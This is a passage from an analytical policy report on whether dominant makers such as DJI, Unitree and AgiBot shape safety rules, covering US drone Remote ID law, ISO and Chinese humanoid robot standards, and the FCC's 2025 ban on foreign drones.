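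This is the strongest case for a manufacturer's influence on American drone law, because the text changed in the direction DJI had argued for. DJI's share of the drones in use probably helped, since it let the company reach many drone pilots. The company urged its readers to comment before the deadline and promised suggestions on what to write. It could also show that radio identification worked. DJI claimed that the FAA had used AeroScope data in investigations, including one into a drone flight at a balloon festival.

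But DJI didn't necessarily cause the change. Others with no stake in its business made similar complaints. Many airport executives feared that the cost of internet reporting would deter compliance, according to AAAE's *FAA Releases Long-Awaited UAS Remote ID Final Rule*, and hobbyists would have objected to a subscription no matter who made their drones. DJI also didn't get everything it wanted, because it had asked the FAA to accept broadcasting as sufficient and keep internet reporting as an alternative way to comply, and the final rule dropped the alternative. The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, criticised the FAA for allowing only one method.

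### What survived of DJI's design

Makers have had to comply with the final rule, Part 89, since September 2022 and pilots since September 2023, although the FAA held off enforcing the pilots' duty until March 2024, as FAA (2024) announced. Comparing it with DroneID shows what the law took over:

| | DroneID and AeroScope | Part 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link | DJI's own link between drone and controller | Frequencies compatible with phones, in practice Wi-Fi or Bluetooth |
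| Format | Proprietary | Must be non-proprietary |
| Intended reader | Authorities with a DJI receiver | Anyone with a suitable device |
| Link from signal to person | DJI account, or a registration number where one is used | FAA registration database, open only to authorised officials |
| Drone's position, altitude and speed; operator's position | Yes | Yes |
| Operator's altitude, time mark and emergency status | Not among the data DJI lists | Yes |

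The FAA's *Part 89—Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) requires drones to broadcast locally most of the information that DJI's DroneID does, but using a non-proprietary specification, so DroneID on its own cannot satisfy the rule. The overlap in content is weak evidence of copying, because any designer of an electronic licence plate would include an identity, a position and the pilot's location.

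The change in who can match a signal to a person matters more for de facto control. With DroneID, investigators who had only the account code needed DJI's help to identify the account holder. Under Part 89, the FAA can make that match, so authorised officers no longer have to ask the manufacturer.

DJI stopped making AeroScope in early 2023. Schulman, who by then worked for Boston Dynamics, thought DJI probably had two reasons: it saw little sense in supporting a tool for American security agencies that kept attacking the company, and the FAA's Remote ID was coming into use (DroneDJ, *DJI halts production of its AeroScope drone detection product*, 2023). He was guessing from outside, but the second reason is what one would expect when a public standard replaces a private one.

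Industry still wrote many of the details. Part 89 requires serial numbers to follow ANSI/CTA-2063-A, an industry standard that the law incorporates by reference, according to eCFR's *Serial numbers*. The FAA set performance requirements for the broadcast and let anyone propose a method of meeting them. Without a shared method, Cox told Maxwell, each maker would have had to develop its own and persuade the FAA to accept it. ASTM therefore approved a companion standard, F3586, in April 2022. ASTM International's *ASTM F3586-22* (2022) gives makers test procedures for showing that a product complies.

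The law also shaped the standard. The first version of F3411 lacked several things that Part 89 required, including tamper resistance, a self-test before flight and an emergency status signal, so Cox's group revised it. ASTM began another revision in July 2024 because drone makers and receiver companies had gathered two years of field data. ASTM International's *Revision of F3411-22a Standard Specification for Remote ID and Tracking* (2024) still lists Cox as the technical contact.

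DJI may have helped to persuade the FAA to choose broadcasting, but the agency could still disqualify one of DJI's products under the finished rule. In January 2023 the FAA accepted DJI's declaration that its Mavic Pro Platinum complied with Part 89, and in July it withdrew the acceptance with immediate effect (FAA, 2023). A drone's built-in signal counts only if the drone's serial number appears on an accepted declaration, so owners would have to attach a module or fly at an FAA-recognised site once pilots had to comply.

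### A signal with no required range

Part 89 sets numerical requirements for accuracy and timing. For example, a drone must report its horizontal position to within 100 feet and send at least one message a second. But ASSURE points out that the rule has no performance requirement for transmission range or power. Instead, the equipment must be designed to "maximize the range" of the broadcast within the legal limits for unlicensed radio devices.

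In A50, 53% of Remote ID messages came from within half a mile of a receiver, and two-thirds came from within a mile. Each additional mile added only about 5%. Pierce Aerospace estimates a range of about 3 nautical miles in towns and 7 in the countryside.

These figures depend on where people flew as well as on how far the signal carried. If pilots had spread their flights evenly over the ten miles around a receiver and it had caught every message, only 1% of the messages would have come from the innermost mile, because it covers one-hundredth of the area. The observed share was two-thirds, which suggests that reception falls off steeply with distance. Pilots may also have clustered near the receivers, most of which the researchers put in or near towns. ASSURE did not fly a drone at known distances to separate the two explanations.

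Manufacturers therefore still decide the range of a broadcast. ASSURE noticed wide differences in how they had implemented Remote ID, with some drones sending as many as 16 messages a second. A manufacturer that chooses a weak transmitter makes its customers harder to find, and the FAA could object only by arguing about what "maximize" means.

A police officer at a stadium can probably read the signal from a drone overhead, but an airport that wants to see every drone for miles around needs several receivers. Internet reporting would have avoided this problem wherever there was a connection. GAO also found that commercial drone companies considered broadcasting inadequate for managing traffic between drones, which needs shared real-time data. The FAA told GAO in May 2026 that a forthcoming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight would provide a way to supply networked data. If it does, some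 of the internet reporting that DJI argued against in 2020 will return, at least for those flights.

### Three legal systems

China requires more of the drone itself than the EU or the United States does. Its mandatory national standard GB 42590-2023, in force since June 2024, requires makers to provide an electronic fence and remote identification. In Chinese aviation rules, an electronic fence normally means geofencing that works with the flight controls, as in DJI's restricted zones. Rules that took effect in 2026 tie a drone's activation to its owner's real-name registration and specify how drones identify themselves in operation.

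| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofencing | Optional for the maker | Not required | Required as an electronic fence |
| Geo-awareness | Required in certain classes | Not required | Not a substitute for the fence |
| Remote ID | Required in certain classes, by direct broadcast | Required for most drones, by broadcast only | Required |
| Activation tied to registration | No EU-wide requirement | Not required | Required from 2026 |

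The EU and the United States chose direct broadcasting separately. The EU adopted its regulation in 2019, before ASTM published F3411 and before the FAA proposed its rule. Like the American rule, the EU regulation requires an open transmission protocol. DJI cited the European decision in its campaign against the FAA's plan. The American rule therefore had at least one possible public model besides AeroScope.

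China's activation rule combines DJI's much older activation step with the real-name registration that the state already required.

### One maker in two countries

A DJI drone will not take off at an airport in Shenzhen because Chinese law requires a geofence. At an airport in Ohio, the same model displays a warning, but the pilot can still fly.

In Shenzhen the state sets the limit. The pilot's drone would also have to stay on the ground if it came from a rival with one per cent of the market, and DJI could not lawfully offer an update that removed the block. DJI decides how the fence works, and may do that well or badly, but the law requires it to have one.

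Ohio is different because, in the years when DJI blocked such flights, a pilot with another brand of drone could often have taken off. DJI had power over its own drones there, but the dominance argument also requires that DJI's choice became the rule for others.

A dominant exporter could also spread its home government's rule abroad, but DJI, which had most of the market in both China and Europe, varied its limits according to local law. A company that has developed a geofence for China might find it cheapest to sell the same one everywhere, and foreign pilots would then be subject to a Chinese standard that their own legislatures had never debated. However, China's standard came into force in June 2024, in the middle of the twelve months during which DJI was replacing blocks with warnings across Europe.

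China is the only one of the three places where the law may have adopted DJI's geofence in its strict form. DJI had been fencing off airports for ten years when the standard appeared, and Chinese officials almost certainly knew about it. But they also had their own reasons to control low-altitude airspace, and would have wanted a geofence even if DJI had never built one, so the order of events doesn't settle whether they copied DJI's. Answering that would require drafting records that show which companies sat in the working group, what they proposed, and whether a clause changed after they objected to it.

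## Who writes safety standards for humanoid and walking robots

Neither the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the main international standards body, nor the Chinese government has yet finished a safety standard specifically for humanoid robots. This makes robots easier to study than drones in one respect, because the committees are working now and the names of some members are public. ISO, a Geneva-based federation of national standards bodies, is drafting a standard that any country may adopt. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has its own committee, and two of the committee's deputy chairs come from the market leaders, Unitree and AgiBot. The premise about adoption holds only if the limits those companies choose appear in what the committees write.

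### Why cutting the power is not a safe stop

The emergency stop button on a robot arm bolted to a factory floor cuts the power, and brakes hold the arm in place. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, lets designers cut the power immediately or after a controlled halt, so the machine ends up unpowered either way.

An unpowered humanoid may topple even with all its joints locked. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of a study group at the engineers' association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) advise designers to assume that any locked pose is unstable. They put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms, and found only two companies whose robots lacked a hard shell.

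As a rough estimate, if the robot were a uniform rod of mass *m* and length *L* tipping over from its feet, the fall would release *mgL*/2, about 530 joules. Its head would hit the floor at √(3*gL*), about 7 metres a second or 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and land more slowly, but it would still be heavy enough to trap a toddler.

Keeping the power on only partly solves the problem. A robot that someone has bumped into may need two quick steps to recover its balance, or may have to crouch before it can switch off, and either movement could hurt a person standing beside it. Most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazard, but Prather and Keller point out that these movements may create one.

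The usual way of proving that a safety function works also fits humanoid and walking robots badly. Engineers rate the function by its probability of failing dangerously in any hour. For the most important safety functions of an industrial robot, ISO 10218 requires performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A thousand robots each working 2,000 hours a year run for two million hours, so a function with that rating should fail dangerously no more than about twice a year across the fleet.

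That rate covers only component failures. A humanoid can also fall when every component works, because the floor is wet or its software misjudges a kerb. Prather and Keller recommend borrowing from the self-driving car industry, where engineers following ISO 21448 look for situations in which a system is unsafe even though it works as designed.

Testers have no agreed way to measure balance either. When the IEEE group reported in September 2025, no published standard contained a test method specifically for humanoids. EUROBench, a five-year European project, had developed tests for skills from balance to lifting, but none had become part of a standard. A complete set of tests may be impractical anyway, because a robot's behaviour depends on its control software, and a new combination of task, floor and software may differ from those already tested.

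Melonee Wise, speaking as chief product officer of the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told a trade fair that no humanoid was yet "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people without handling the same objects. Tech Briefs (2025) reports that Agility's robot was moving boxes in a confined area at the same event. Her admission deserves some weight because a maker has little to gain from saying this about its own kind of product, except perhaps an advantage over less careful rivals.

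### What the existing standards leave out

ISO has safety standards for several kinds of robot, but none fully covers humanoids. *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, a notice from the British standards body BSI about a proposed new standard, lists the gaps. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their installation but not the risks of a robot that moves about. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that balance actively. ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't apply in factories.

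ISO 10218 may still cover a humanoid's arms, though not its walking. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes a revision that took nearly eight years and added rules for robots that work beside people. The revised definition of an industrial robot includes an arm fixed to a mobile platform.

ISO 13482 addresses falling only in general terms. It requires makers to minimise mechanical instability and refers them to wheelchair tests. euRobotics' *ISO standardisation newsletter* (2017) lists the three types of machine that the standard's drafters used as examples: mobile servants, carriers of people, and devices that assist a person's body. A two-legged servant robot as heavy as its owner fits the first type, but a wheelchair test can't show how it would recover from a push.

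ISO is revising the standard to cover service robots more broadly. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the proposed text deals with identifying hazards and assessing risk, but sets no limits and proposes no testing methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, criticises these omissions. For now, the maker of a household humanoid decides how stable the robot must be, subject to product safety law where it sells the robot.

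Only one of the safety standards that Prather and Keller reviewed, the American R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, did not exclude legged machines. It requires stable operation during travel but addresses only one cause of instability, a load that is too heavy or too far from the robot's base. It seems to have been written without walking robots in mind.

### The path from proposal to published standard

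ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the industrial part of this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. ISO's robotics committee, TC 299, is responsible for the standard. According to ISO, the committee has 33 national standards bodies as participating members and 10 as observers, with a Swedish secretariat.

Participating members vote on each proposed project. Under ISO's directives, a proposal passes if two-thirds of those voting approve and, in a committee of this size, at least five members name experts to do the work. The experts form a working group and write a working draft. National bodies then comment on a committee draft, which the group revises until it has broad agreement.

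The next version, the draft international standard, goes to a vote of all ISO's members. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. If a final draft is needed, members get two months to accept or reject it.

These rules limit the influence of market share. If all 33 participating members voted on a draft and nobody else did, nine votes against would stop it. China has one vote, the same as Sweden, however many robots its companies sell. A Chinese manufacturer that wanted to block a draft would have to persuade its own national body and eight others. Blocking a draft is also easier than writing one, and it would leave every manufacturer free to carry on as before.

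By June 2026 ISO 25785-1 had reached stage 30.20, at which national bodies comment on the committee draft, according to ISO. The vote of all members had not yet taken place. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an account by a parts supplier in the working group, dates the start of the work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. Aaron Prather of ASTM, who led the IEEE study group, said in a September 2025 interview that he expected standards for humanoids within 18 to 36 months (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). The early end of that range, spring 2027, now looks unlikely.

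Even when finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It would leave out many places where people expect to meet humanoids, such as homes and the British supermarkets where a hundred AgiBot robots guide shoppers. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely by remote. Military robots are outside the committee's remit, so ISO's work won't cover the rifle-carrying robot dogs that the makers' 2022 pledge failed to prevent.

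ISO lists a separate working draft, ISO 25874, of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, which may fill some of the gaps. Because these requirements are general, another standard or the manufacturer would still have to define a safe fall in a living room.

### From an ISO text to presumed compliance in Europe

An ISO standard has no legal force of its own. Robotics 24/7's *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards* notes that many robot safety guidelines are voluntary in the United States, while governments in Europe and Canada increasingly require specific measures. National bodies can reissue an ISO text as their own standard, as the American and Canadian bodies did with ISO 10218.

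Europe adds two more steps. DIN's *Robotics*, a project entry from Germany's standards body, lists the planned European version as prEN ISO 25785-1, under a CEN committee. CEN's members are European national bodies, so the Chinese and American bodies have no vote there. Once CEN adopts a European standard, its members must publish it nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

Makers can help write the standard, but the European Commission then decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Citation would give robots that meet the standard a presumption of compliance with the parts of the Machinery Regulation it covers, similar to the presumption that drones can get. The Commission can refuse to cite the standard if it falls short of the law, or cite only part of it.

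The timing initially favours manufacturers, because the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, more than a year before ISO 25785-1 is due. Until then, a company selling a walking robot in the EU must assess the risks itself and make its own case that the design meets the law. Early entrants will therefore choose how slowly a humanoid walks near people and how it goes down when it fails. By the time the standard appears, they will have products and test records to defend, and a committee may hesitate to prohibit designs already used in factories.

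### Who sits in the ISO working group

TC 299's twelfth working group is drafting ISO 25785-1. Tech Briefs names three leaders of the American delegation: Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, Carole Franklin of the trade association A3, and Kevin Reese of Agility Robotics, whom it lists as project leader. The wording doesn't make clear whether Reese leads the whole project or only the American part. Either way, Agility has far more influence on the draft than its sales would suggest, since it shipped under 4% of the world's humanoids in 2025.

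Werner's *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* reports that 40 to 50 experts attended a meeting in Barcelona. The group includes people from outside the robot makers, such as Novanta, which sells parts to them, and the engineering consultancy Exponent, which has two staff in the group. Neighbouring groups also draw on both industry and academia. An officer of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, convenes the group responsible for ISO 10218, while the convenor for service robot safety has a mainly academic record, judging by a Royal Academy of Engineering profile.

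The number of members from China, or from robot makers as a whole, is not public. ISO's page for the committee names its working groups but not the experts in them, and Werner gives no breakdown. The evidence of American leadership comes from an American trade magazine's coverage of the American delegation, which would naturally mention Americans, so the committee may well include many Chinese experts too.

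A company gains influence by sending people to multi-day meetings over three years and offering to write the text. Novanta describes smaller groups that refine the language between meetings, and lists learning early where regulation is heading among the benefits of taking part. A company that sent no engineers would have little say, even with 40% of the market.

Novanta also says the group wants to avoid overly prescriptive requirements by defining safety outcomes and letting manufacturers choose how to reach them. This approach is common in standards and sensible while control software changes every few months, but it also leaves manufacturers much of their discretion. If the standard requires a robot to keep the risk of falling on someone acceptably low but gives no speed or distance, each manufacturer still chooses both and can now cite an international standard in support.

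### The IEEE group and the tests nobody has written

The IEEE study group had more than 60 members and met for over a year. Oitzman describes its aim as finding the gaps in existing standards, so that the bodies that write rules could start from an agreed list. The group did not write any rules itself.

Prather and Keller identify classification, stability and human–robot interaction as the three gaps. Classification comes first because a committee must define a machine before it can say which rules apply. The group's members argued hard over classification. On interaction, Prather and Keller warn that people overestimate robots that look human, and that a technically safe movement, such as a fast arm swing, can still frighten a bystander. Working at a robot's pace may also strain the people who do the steps before and after the robot's.

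The group sees stability as the main obstacle. Standards bodies don't share a definition of the word, which can mean that a control system settles into a steady state, that a machine harms nobody, or that it stays upright. The group recommends that ASTM develop test methods, that IEEE develop measures of balance, and that ISO then use the results to set minimum thresholds.

Much of the decision may lie in which test the committee chooses. If it scores robots on how hard a push they can withstand, a maker whose robot recovers with quick steps will do well. If it instead measures how gently a robot lands, makers that add padding or teach the robot to fold up will have the advantage. Both tests are reasonable, and a company that supplies the test rig or the data could favour its own design without proposing any limits.

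Oitzman concluded that, because the standards were missing, companies could not safely put humanoids among people and so could not deploy them in volume before 2027 at the earliest. Makers have since shipped tens of thousands without waiting for the standard, but few have gone to factories or shops, so he may still be right about those workplaces.

### China's committee

MIIT set up MIIT/TC08, its standards committee for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, on 26 December 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, reports that the committee has six working groups, one of them for safety. The chairman is Xie Shaofeng, the ministry's chief engineer. The five deputy chairs are Unitree's Wang Xingxing, AgiBot's Peng Zhihui, the heads of two state-owned innovation centres, and Liang Jing of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, which provides the secretariat.

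The full membership is public. Sorted by employer, the 76 names in SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* come out as follows:

| Type of member | Seats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 35 | 46% |
| Humanoid innovation centres registered as companies | 5 | 7% |
| Universities | 14 | 18% |
| State and research institutes, one association and the ministry itself | 22 | 29% |

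SESEC's statement that more than half the members come from enterprises is therefore true only if the innovation centres count as enterprises, and SESEC describes the two centres that hold deputy chairs as state-owned. Without the centres, companies are a large minority. Around 20 of the 35 companies make robots. The rest include a power grid operator, the appliance makers Haier and Hisense, the carmaker Chery and the online retailer JD.com, which look more like future customers.

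Unitree and AgiBot lead in sales but together hold two of the 76 seats, while three of the ministry's institutes hold two seats each. The two companies do hold two of the five deputy chair posts, which probably matter more than ordinary seats in setting the agenda.

Every company on the committee is Chinese-owned. A foreign maker that wants to sell humanoids in China has to meet whatever requirements the committee produces, without having had a seat on it. At ISO, by contrast, China's national body can send experts and vote.

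The committee also has rivals inside China, and SESEC expects it to complicate an existing rivalry over AI standards. MIIT/TC08 writes sector standards, which apply within one industry, while other committees handle national standards. A deputy chair there therefore has no automatic say over a national standard, although the same companies often take part in both kinds of committee.

### What China has standardised so far

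The two main kinds of Chinese national standard are mandatory (numbered GB) and recommended (numbered GB/T). Companies may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard. They may ignore a recommended standard unless a law, contract or purchaser requires it. Sector standards are also recommended, with few exceptions. China's electronic fence requirement for drones is in a mandatory standard.

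| Date (2026) | Document | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Standards system in six areas, with 52 priority standards | MIIT/TC08 | Plan |
| June | Proposed sector standards for substations, appliance factories, after-sales service and interconnection | MIIT | Recommended once adopted |
| August | Draft guideline aiming at 100 key standards by 2028 | MIIT | Plan, open to comment until September |
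| Autumn | Six national standards, in effect from April 2027 | State Administration for Market Regulation | Recommended, at least for the one on perception |
| 30 November | Ethics guidelines for research and development | Ministry of Science and Technology | Guidance |
| 2 December | Nine proposed national standards, including humanoid electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design | MIIT | Mandatory once adopted |

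Until December, little of this concerned safety. SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* describes the February plan, to which more than 120 institutes, companies and users contributed. Safety and ethics together form one of the plan's six areas. SESEC also lists 13 related projects, most of them from an AI committee, which mainly cover data, models and evaluation. One deals with trustworthiness, but judging by the titles, none deals with what happens when a robot falls.

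The June proposals dealt with whether humanoids are useful in particular jobs. 周 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景*, reports that wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points in electrical substations, and that the lack of a standard was holding back the use of humanoids there. A standard written to open a market may include safety clauses, but its purpose is to give buyers the confidence to order.

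The August guideline set the target of 100 standards by 2028 and called for at least 200 companies to promote and apply them. *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (周, 2026) lists grading methods for robots' abilities, a unique identifier for each machine, requirements for factory work, ethical constraints, and assessments of social impact. Xinhua reports that China and other countries already had more than 100 humanoid standards in development or early study. Meeting the target could therefore mostly mean finishing and sorting existing projects.

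Of the six national standards that followed, one sets general rules and another covers platforms for testing robots in simulation. The other four separately cover how robots perceive their surroundings, plan, control their movement and carry out tasks. According to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026), the perception standard is meant to make products easier to compare. The motion control standard may well include requirements on balance, but none of the six is specifically about safety.

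Then, within three days, two ministries acted on ethics and safety. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) describes the science ministry's guidelines of 30 November. Robots must carry a visible sign that they are robots, and people must be able to suspend, adjust or end what a robot is doing. Developers of robots for children, the elderly and disabled people should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation. The guidelines cover research and development, and Xinhua mentions no penalty for ignoring them.

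MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), the notice of 2 December, carries more force because the nine standards it proposes would be mandatory. The public has from 3 to 9 December to object. A week is short, but this stage only decides whether to start the projects, which is roughly what ISO's members decide when they vote on a proposal.

The ethics standard would go into much more detail than the guidelines. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, list some of its planned requirements:

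- The robot keeps reminding people that it is a robot for as long as it is on.
- It asks the user to confirm before any intimate physical contact.
- The user can turn off its emotional mode with one control, and the robot may not encourage emotional dependence.
- Each robot has a unique code that nobody can alter, and its data must be destroyed irreversibly when it is scrapped.

Much less is known about the mechanical safety standard, which matters more for falls. The notice gives the standard's title but nothing about speed, force or what a robot should do when it loses power.

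### Makers' rules or the state's

One reading of the Chinese record is that makers are writing their own rules with government approval. Unitree, UBTech and Xiaomi helped to draft the perception standard, and all three have seats on the ministry's committee. Most of the standards so far are ones makers would want anyway, because common terms, interfaces and grades make robots easier to sell.

Daimon Robotics, a smaller company that makes camera-based touch sensors, shows how the benefit can work. It was the only company of its kind among the drafters of the perception standard, and Gasgoo reports that the drafters wrote practices involving such sensors into it. Buyers who ask for the standard may then be more likely to need Daimon's sensors. The article reads like a company announcement, and its headline credits Daimon with all six standards while the text describes work on one, so the company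 may be overstating its part. Even so, Daimon influenced the standard through its expertise, although it leads no ranking of humanoid makers.

The other reading is that the state directs the work and makers comply. A ministry official chairs the committee, the ministry chose the target of 100 standards, and the December notice came from its science and technology department. The planned ethics standard is the best evidence for this, because makers had few commercial reasons to ask for it. A company that sells companion robots, for example, earns more if owners grow attached to them. An unalterable code on every machine also helps the authorities trace it, much as real-name activation does for drones.

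Even a costly rule can suit large makers, though. Destroying data securely and building in confirmation steps is less of a burden for AgiBot than for its many small rivals. If the leading companies supported the ethics standard for that reason, it would partly reflect their interests after all. The committee's published records don't show who first suggested the standard.

The two readings are compatible if the ministry chooses the subjects and deadlines while companies supply the technical content. This seems the most likely arrangement, since officials have no test data of their own and companies cannot make a standard mandatory. The dominance argument would then apply to the numbers in a standard but not to the decision to have one.

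The text of the mechanical safety standard should help to settle this. For example, it might cap walking speed near people. If the cap matches the default that Unitree and AgiBot already ship, and smaller rivals have to change theirs, that would support the dominance argument. If the two leaders have to slow down or redesign their robots, the state has overruled the most powerful makers in the market. Perhaps the most likely result is a cap that no maker's robots exceed, which would prove nothing. It would also help to know whether the ministry took the figure from injury research, which all the makers could have read.

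The same test applies to ISO 25785-1, where the manufacturers known to have leading roles are American companies with small sales. If the final text reflects how Agility's or Boston Dynamics' robots already stop, smaller manufacturers rather than the dominant ones will have shaped the standard. The dominance argument holds only if the limits come from the companies that sell the most, and on present evidence that could happen more easily in China than at ISO.

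### What Chinese influence abroad would look like

Most new humanoids go to customers in China, so a mandatory Chinese standard would cover them even if it influenced no other country. Evidence that it shaped practice abroad would have to come from outside China.

One kind of evidence of Chinese influence would be an ISO text that adopted Chinese requirements. TC 299 has a working group on humanoid robot datasets, and ISO lists a working draft, ISO 26264-1, that entered study in April 2026. China has its own series on humanoid robot datasets, one part of which was open for public comment by October. If the two texts share definitions and structure, and the Chinese one came first, that would be good evidence of influence. However, it would concern training data and show little about who decides how a robot may behave near people. A better test of that would be to compare China's mechanical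 safety standard with the next drafts of ISO 25785-1 and the comments China's national body submits.

Chinese standards could also spread through purchasing terms. A supermarket chain or car plant outside China might ask for robots that meet a GB/T standard, which would make the standard a norm there without any government adopting it. This could happen before 2028, while ISO has no comparable standard for buyers to cite.

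A third kind of evidence would be robots that keep Chinese features in countries whose laws do not require them. DJI's geofencing is a counterexample, since its drones block take-off at airports in China and only warn in Europe. But a geofence is software, which is cheap to change for another country. A guard over a pinch point, a brake or a softer shell is hardware, and a factory that makes one version for China has a reason to make the same one for every market. China's mechanical safety standard is therefore more likely to affect robots sold abroad than its ethics standard, because a software update could switch off most of what the ethics standard requires.

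The EU's AI Act also requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, so a Chinese robot in Hamburg that announces what it is may only be obeying European law. The one-touch control for the emotional mode would be a better sign that the robot follows Chinese rules, as would any guard or brake that European rules don't require.

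## Import restrictions as a check on manufacturers

A Chinese manufacturer's settings can reach a shop in Hamburg or Ohio only if the authorities there allow its robots to be imported. This is a serious objection to the dominance argument. However many drones DJI sells, a government can overrule the company by barring it from the market. In December 2025 the United States barred nearly every new model of foreign drone.

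An import ban based on who built a machine, or where, sets no rules for how the remaining machines behave. A government sets such rules when it says what any machine must do before it can be sold, as the EU does with its drone classes. Suppose a country bans a dominant maker whose drones all stop climbing at 120 metres, and the next most popular drone can climb to 500. The ban removes a safety limit along with the maker, and the remaining makers will decide whether to bring the limit back.

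### How a refused radio approval keeps a drone out

Congress started the process in Section 1709 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. It directed the FCC to put communications and video equipment from two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel Robotics, on the Covered List if a national security agency found that the equipment posed an unacceptable risk.

On 21 December 2025 the FCC received a much broader finding from a group of agencies convened by the White House, which had concluded that drones and critical components from any foreign country posed such a risk. The FCC listed them all the next day. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (FCC, 2025) includes flight controllers, navigation systems, batteries and motors among the critical components. The title of an alert from the law firm Wiley, *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind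 Action* (2025), suggests that its lawyers had not expected the listing.

The ban works through radio regulation, because drones exchange signals with their controllers and most wireless devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. Listed equipment can't get this authorisation, so a new foreign model can't lawfully enter the country, even if the FAA has no objection to how it flies. According to an FCC fact sheet (2025), the commission cannot change the list on its own and must carry out what the security agencies determine.

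Authorisations the FCC had already granted stayed valid, so approved models remained on sale and in use. This protects people who have already bought a drone, but it also favours older designs, because Americans cannot buy a new DJI model even if it avoids obstacles better than the approved ones.

The FCC identified most of the newly listed equipment by place of production, so a French company could in principle avoid the listing by building its drones and their critical parts in Ohio. DJI and Autel can't, because section 1709 names them and covers their equipment wherever they make it. *Latest FCC, DOJ, DHS Actions on Drones Indicate an Increased Focus* (Inman, Goel and colleagues, 2026) adds that the section also applies to the two companies' subsidiaries, affiliates and partners, and to any firm that licenses their technology.

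### How the ban could also stop a safety fix

In 2017 DJI told owners of its Spark drone to install an update to the battery software or lose the use of the drone. Suppose that its engineers had found a similar fault in another model at the end of December 2025. Americans could still buy and fly that model, but DJI could not lawfully have sent them the fix. The reason lies in how the FCC treats changes to equipment it has approved:

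1. The FCC authorises a device as the maker presented it. To alter the device later, the maker uses a procedure called a permissive change. A Class I change does not degrade the characteristics that the maker reported, and generally needs no filing. For a Class II change, the maker must submit test results and wait for the FCC to accept them.
2. In October 2025 the FCC barred equipment on the Covered List from making permissive changes. The rule took effect in December.
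3. On 22 December the FCC listed foreign drones, including models it had already authorised. Those models kept their authorisation but lost the right to change, and the bar applied to software as well as hardware.
4. The maker could otherwise have applied for a new authorisation of the altered drone, but listed equipment can't receive one.

An owner could therefore keep flying with the faulty software while the only company able to fix it was barred from doing so. Nobody seems to have wanted this, and on 21 January 2026, about four weeks after the listing, the FCC's engineering office waived the bar for Class I software and firmware updates. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026), released on 8 May, extended the waiver until at least 1 January 2029 and added Class II updates. The office also plans to recommend that the commission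 make the waiver permanent through a rule. DroneXL (2026) counted the May notice as the third time the office had eased the practical effects of the list, since it had also had to allow updates for foreign-made internet routers.

The waiver covers updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including security patches and changes that keep a drone working with new phones. A battery fix qualifies, but it is less clear whether a change to a safety limit does. DJI could argue that restoring its airport blocking reduces harm, although this would mostly protect people in aircraft who never bought a drone. DJI would find it much harder to make that argument for an update that removed a height cap. The FCC may therefore have gained some formal authority over the kind of change that DJI made freely in January 2025. But a Class I change needs no filing, so the commission would probably learn of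 one only from complaints.

In July 2026 the FCC's chairman circulated a draft order that could narrow this again by requiring full recertification of any modification by a company named on the list. Since the FCC can't certify such a company's equipment, the requirement would bar DJI from modifying its drones unless the waiver took precedence. The same package proposed writing the waiver into the rules, which suggests that the FCC did not intend such a bar. Inman and colleagues expected the commission to adopt some version of the draft on 22 July.

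The waiver also fits poorly with one of the reasons for the ban. The security agencies had warned that foreign drones could be "disabled at will via software updates," yet the FCC kept the update channel open because otherwise nobody could have patched a large fleet of existing drones. That was probably the right choice for owners, but it leaves DJI's power over drones already in American hands almost intact until at least 2029, and DJI made the great majority of the drones that ASSURE detected.

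### What a drone must do to get in

If the American measures set safety norms, the conditions for entry should reflect those norms. The FCC has created several exemptions since December. In January it exempted drones on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list of approved products and drones that meet the Buy American standard. TV Technology's *FCC Exempts Some Drones, Accessories From Import Ban on Foreign-Made UAVs* names the American company AeroVironment among the beneficiaries and reports that drone components from Nvidia, Sony and Samsung could also be imported. In March the Pentagon granted the first conditional approvals, for specific products such as SiFly's Q12 drone. In June the FCC (2026) exempted toy drones.

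| Way into the American market | What decides it | Limits on how the drone flies |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | FCC authorisation before the listing | None |
| Blue UAS list, until January 2028 | The Pentagon has cleared the product | None in the FCC's exemption |
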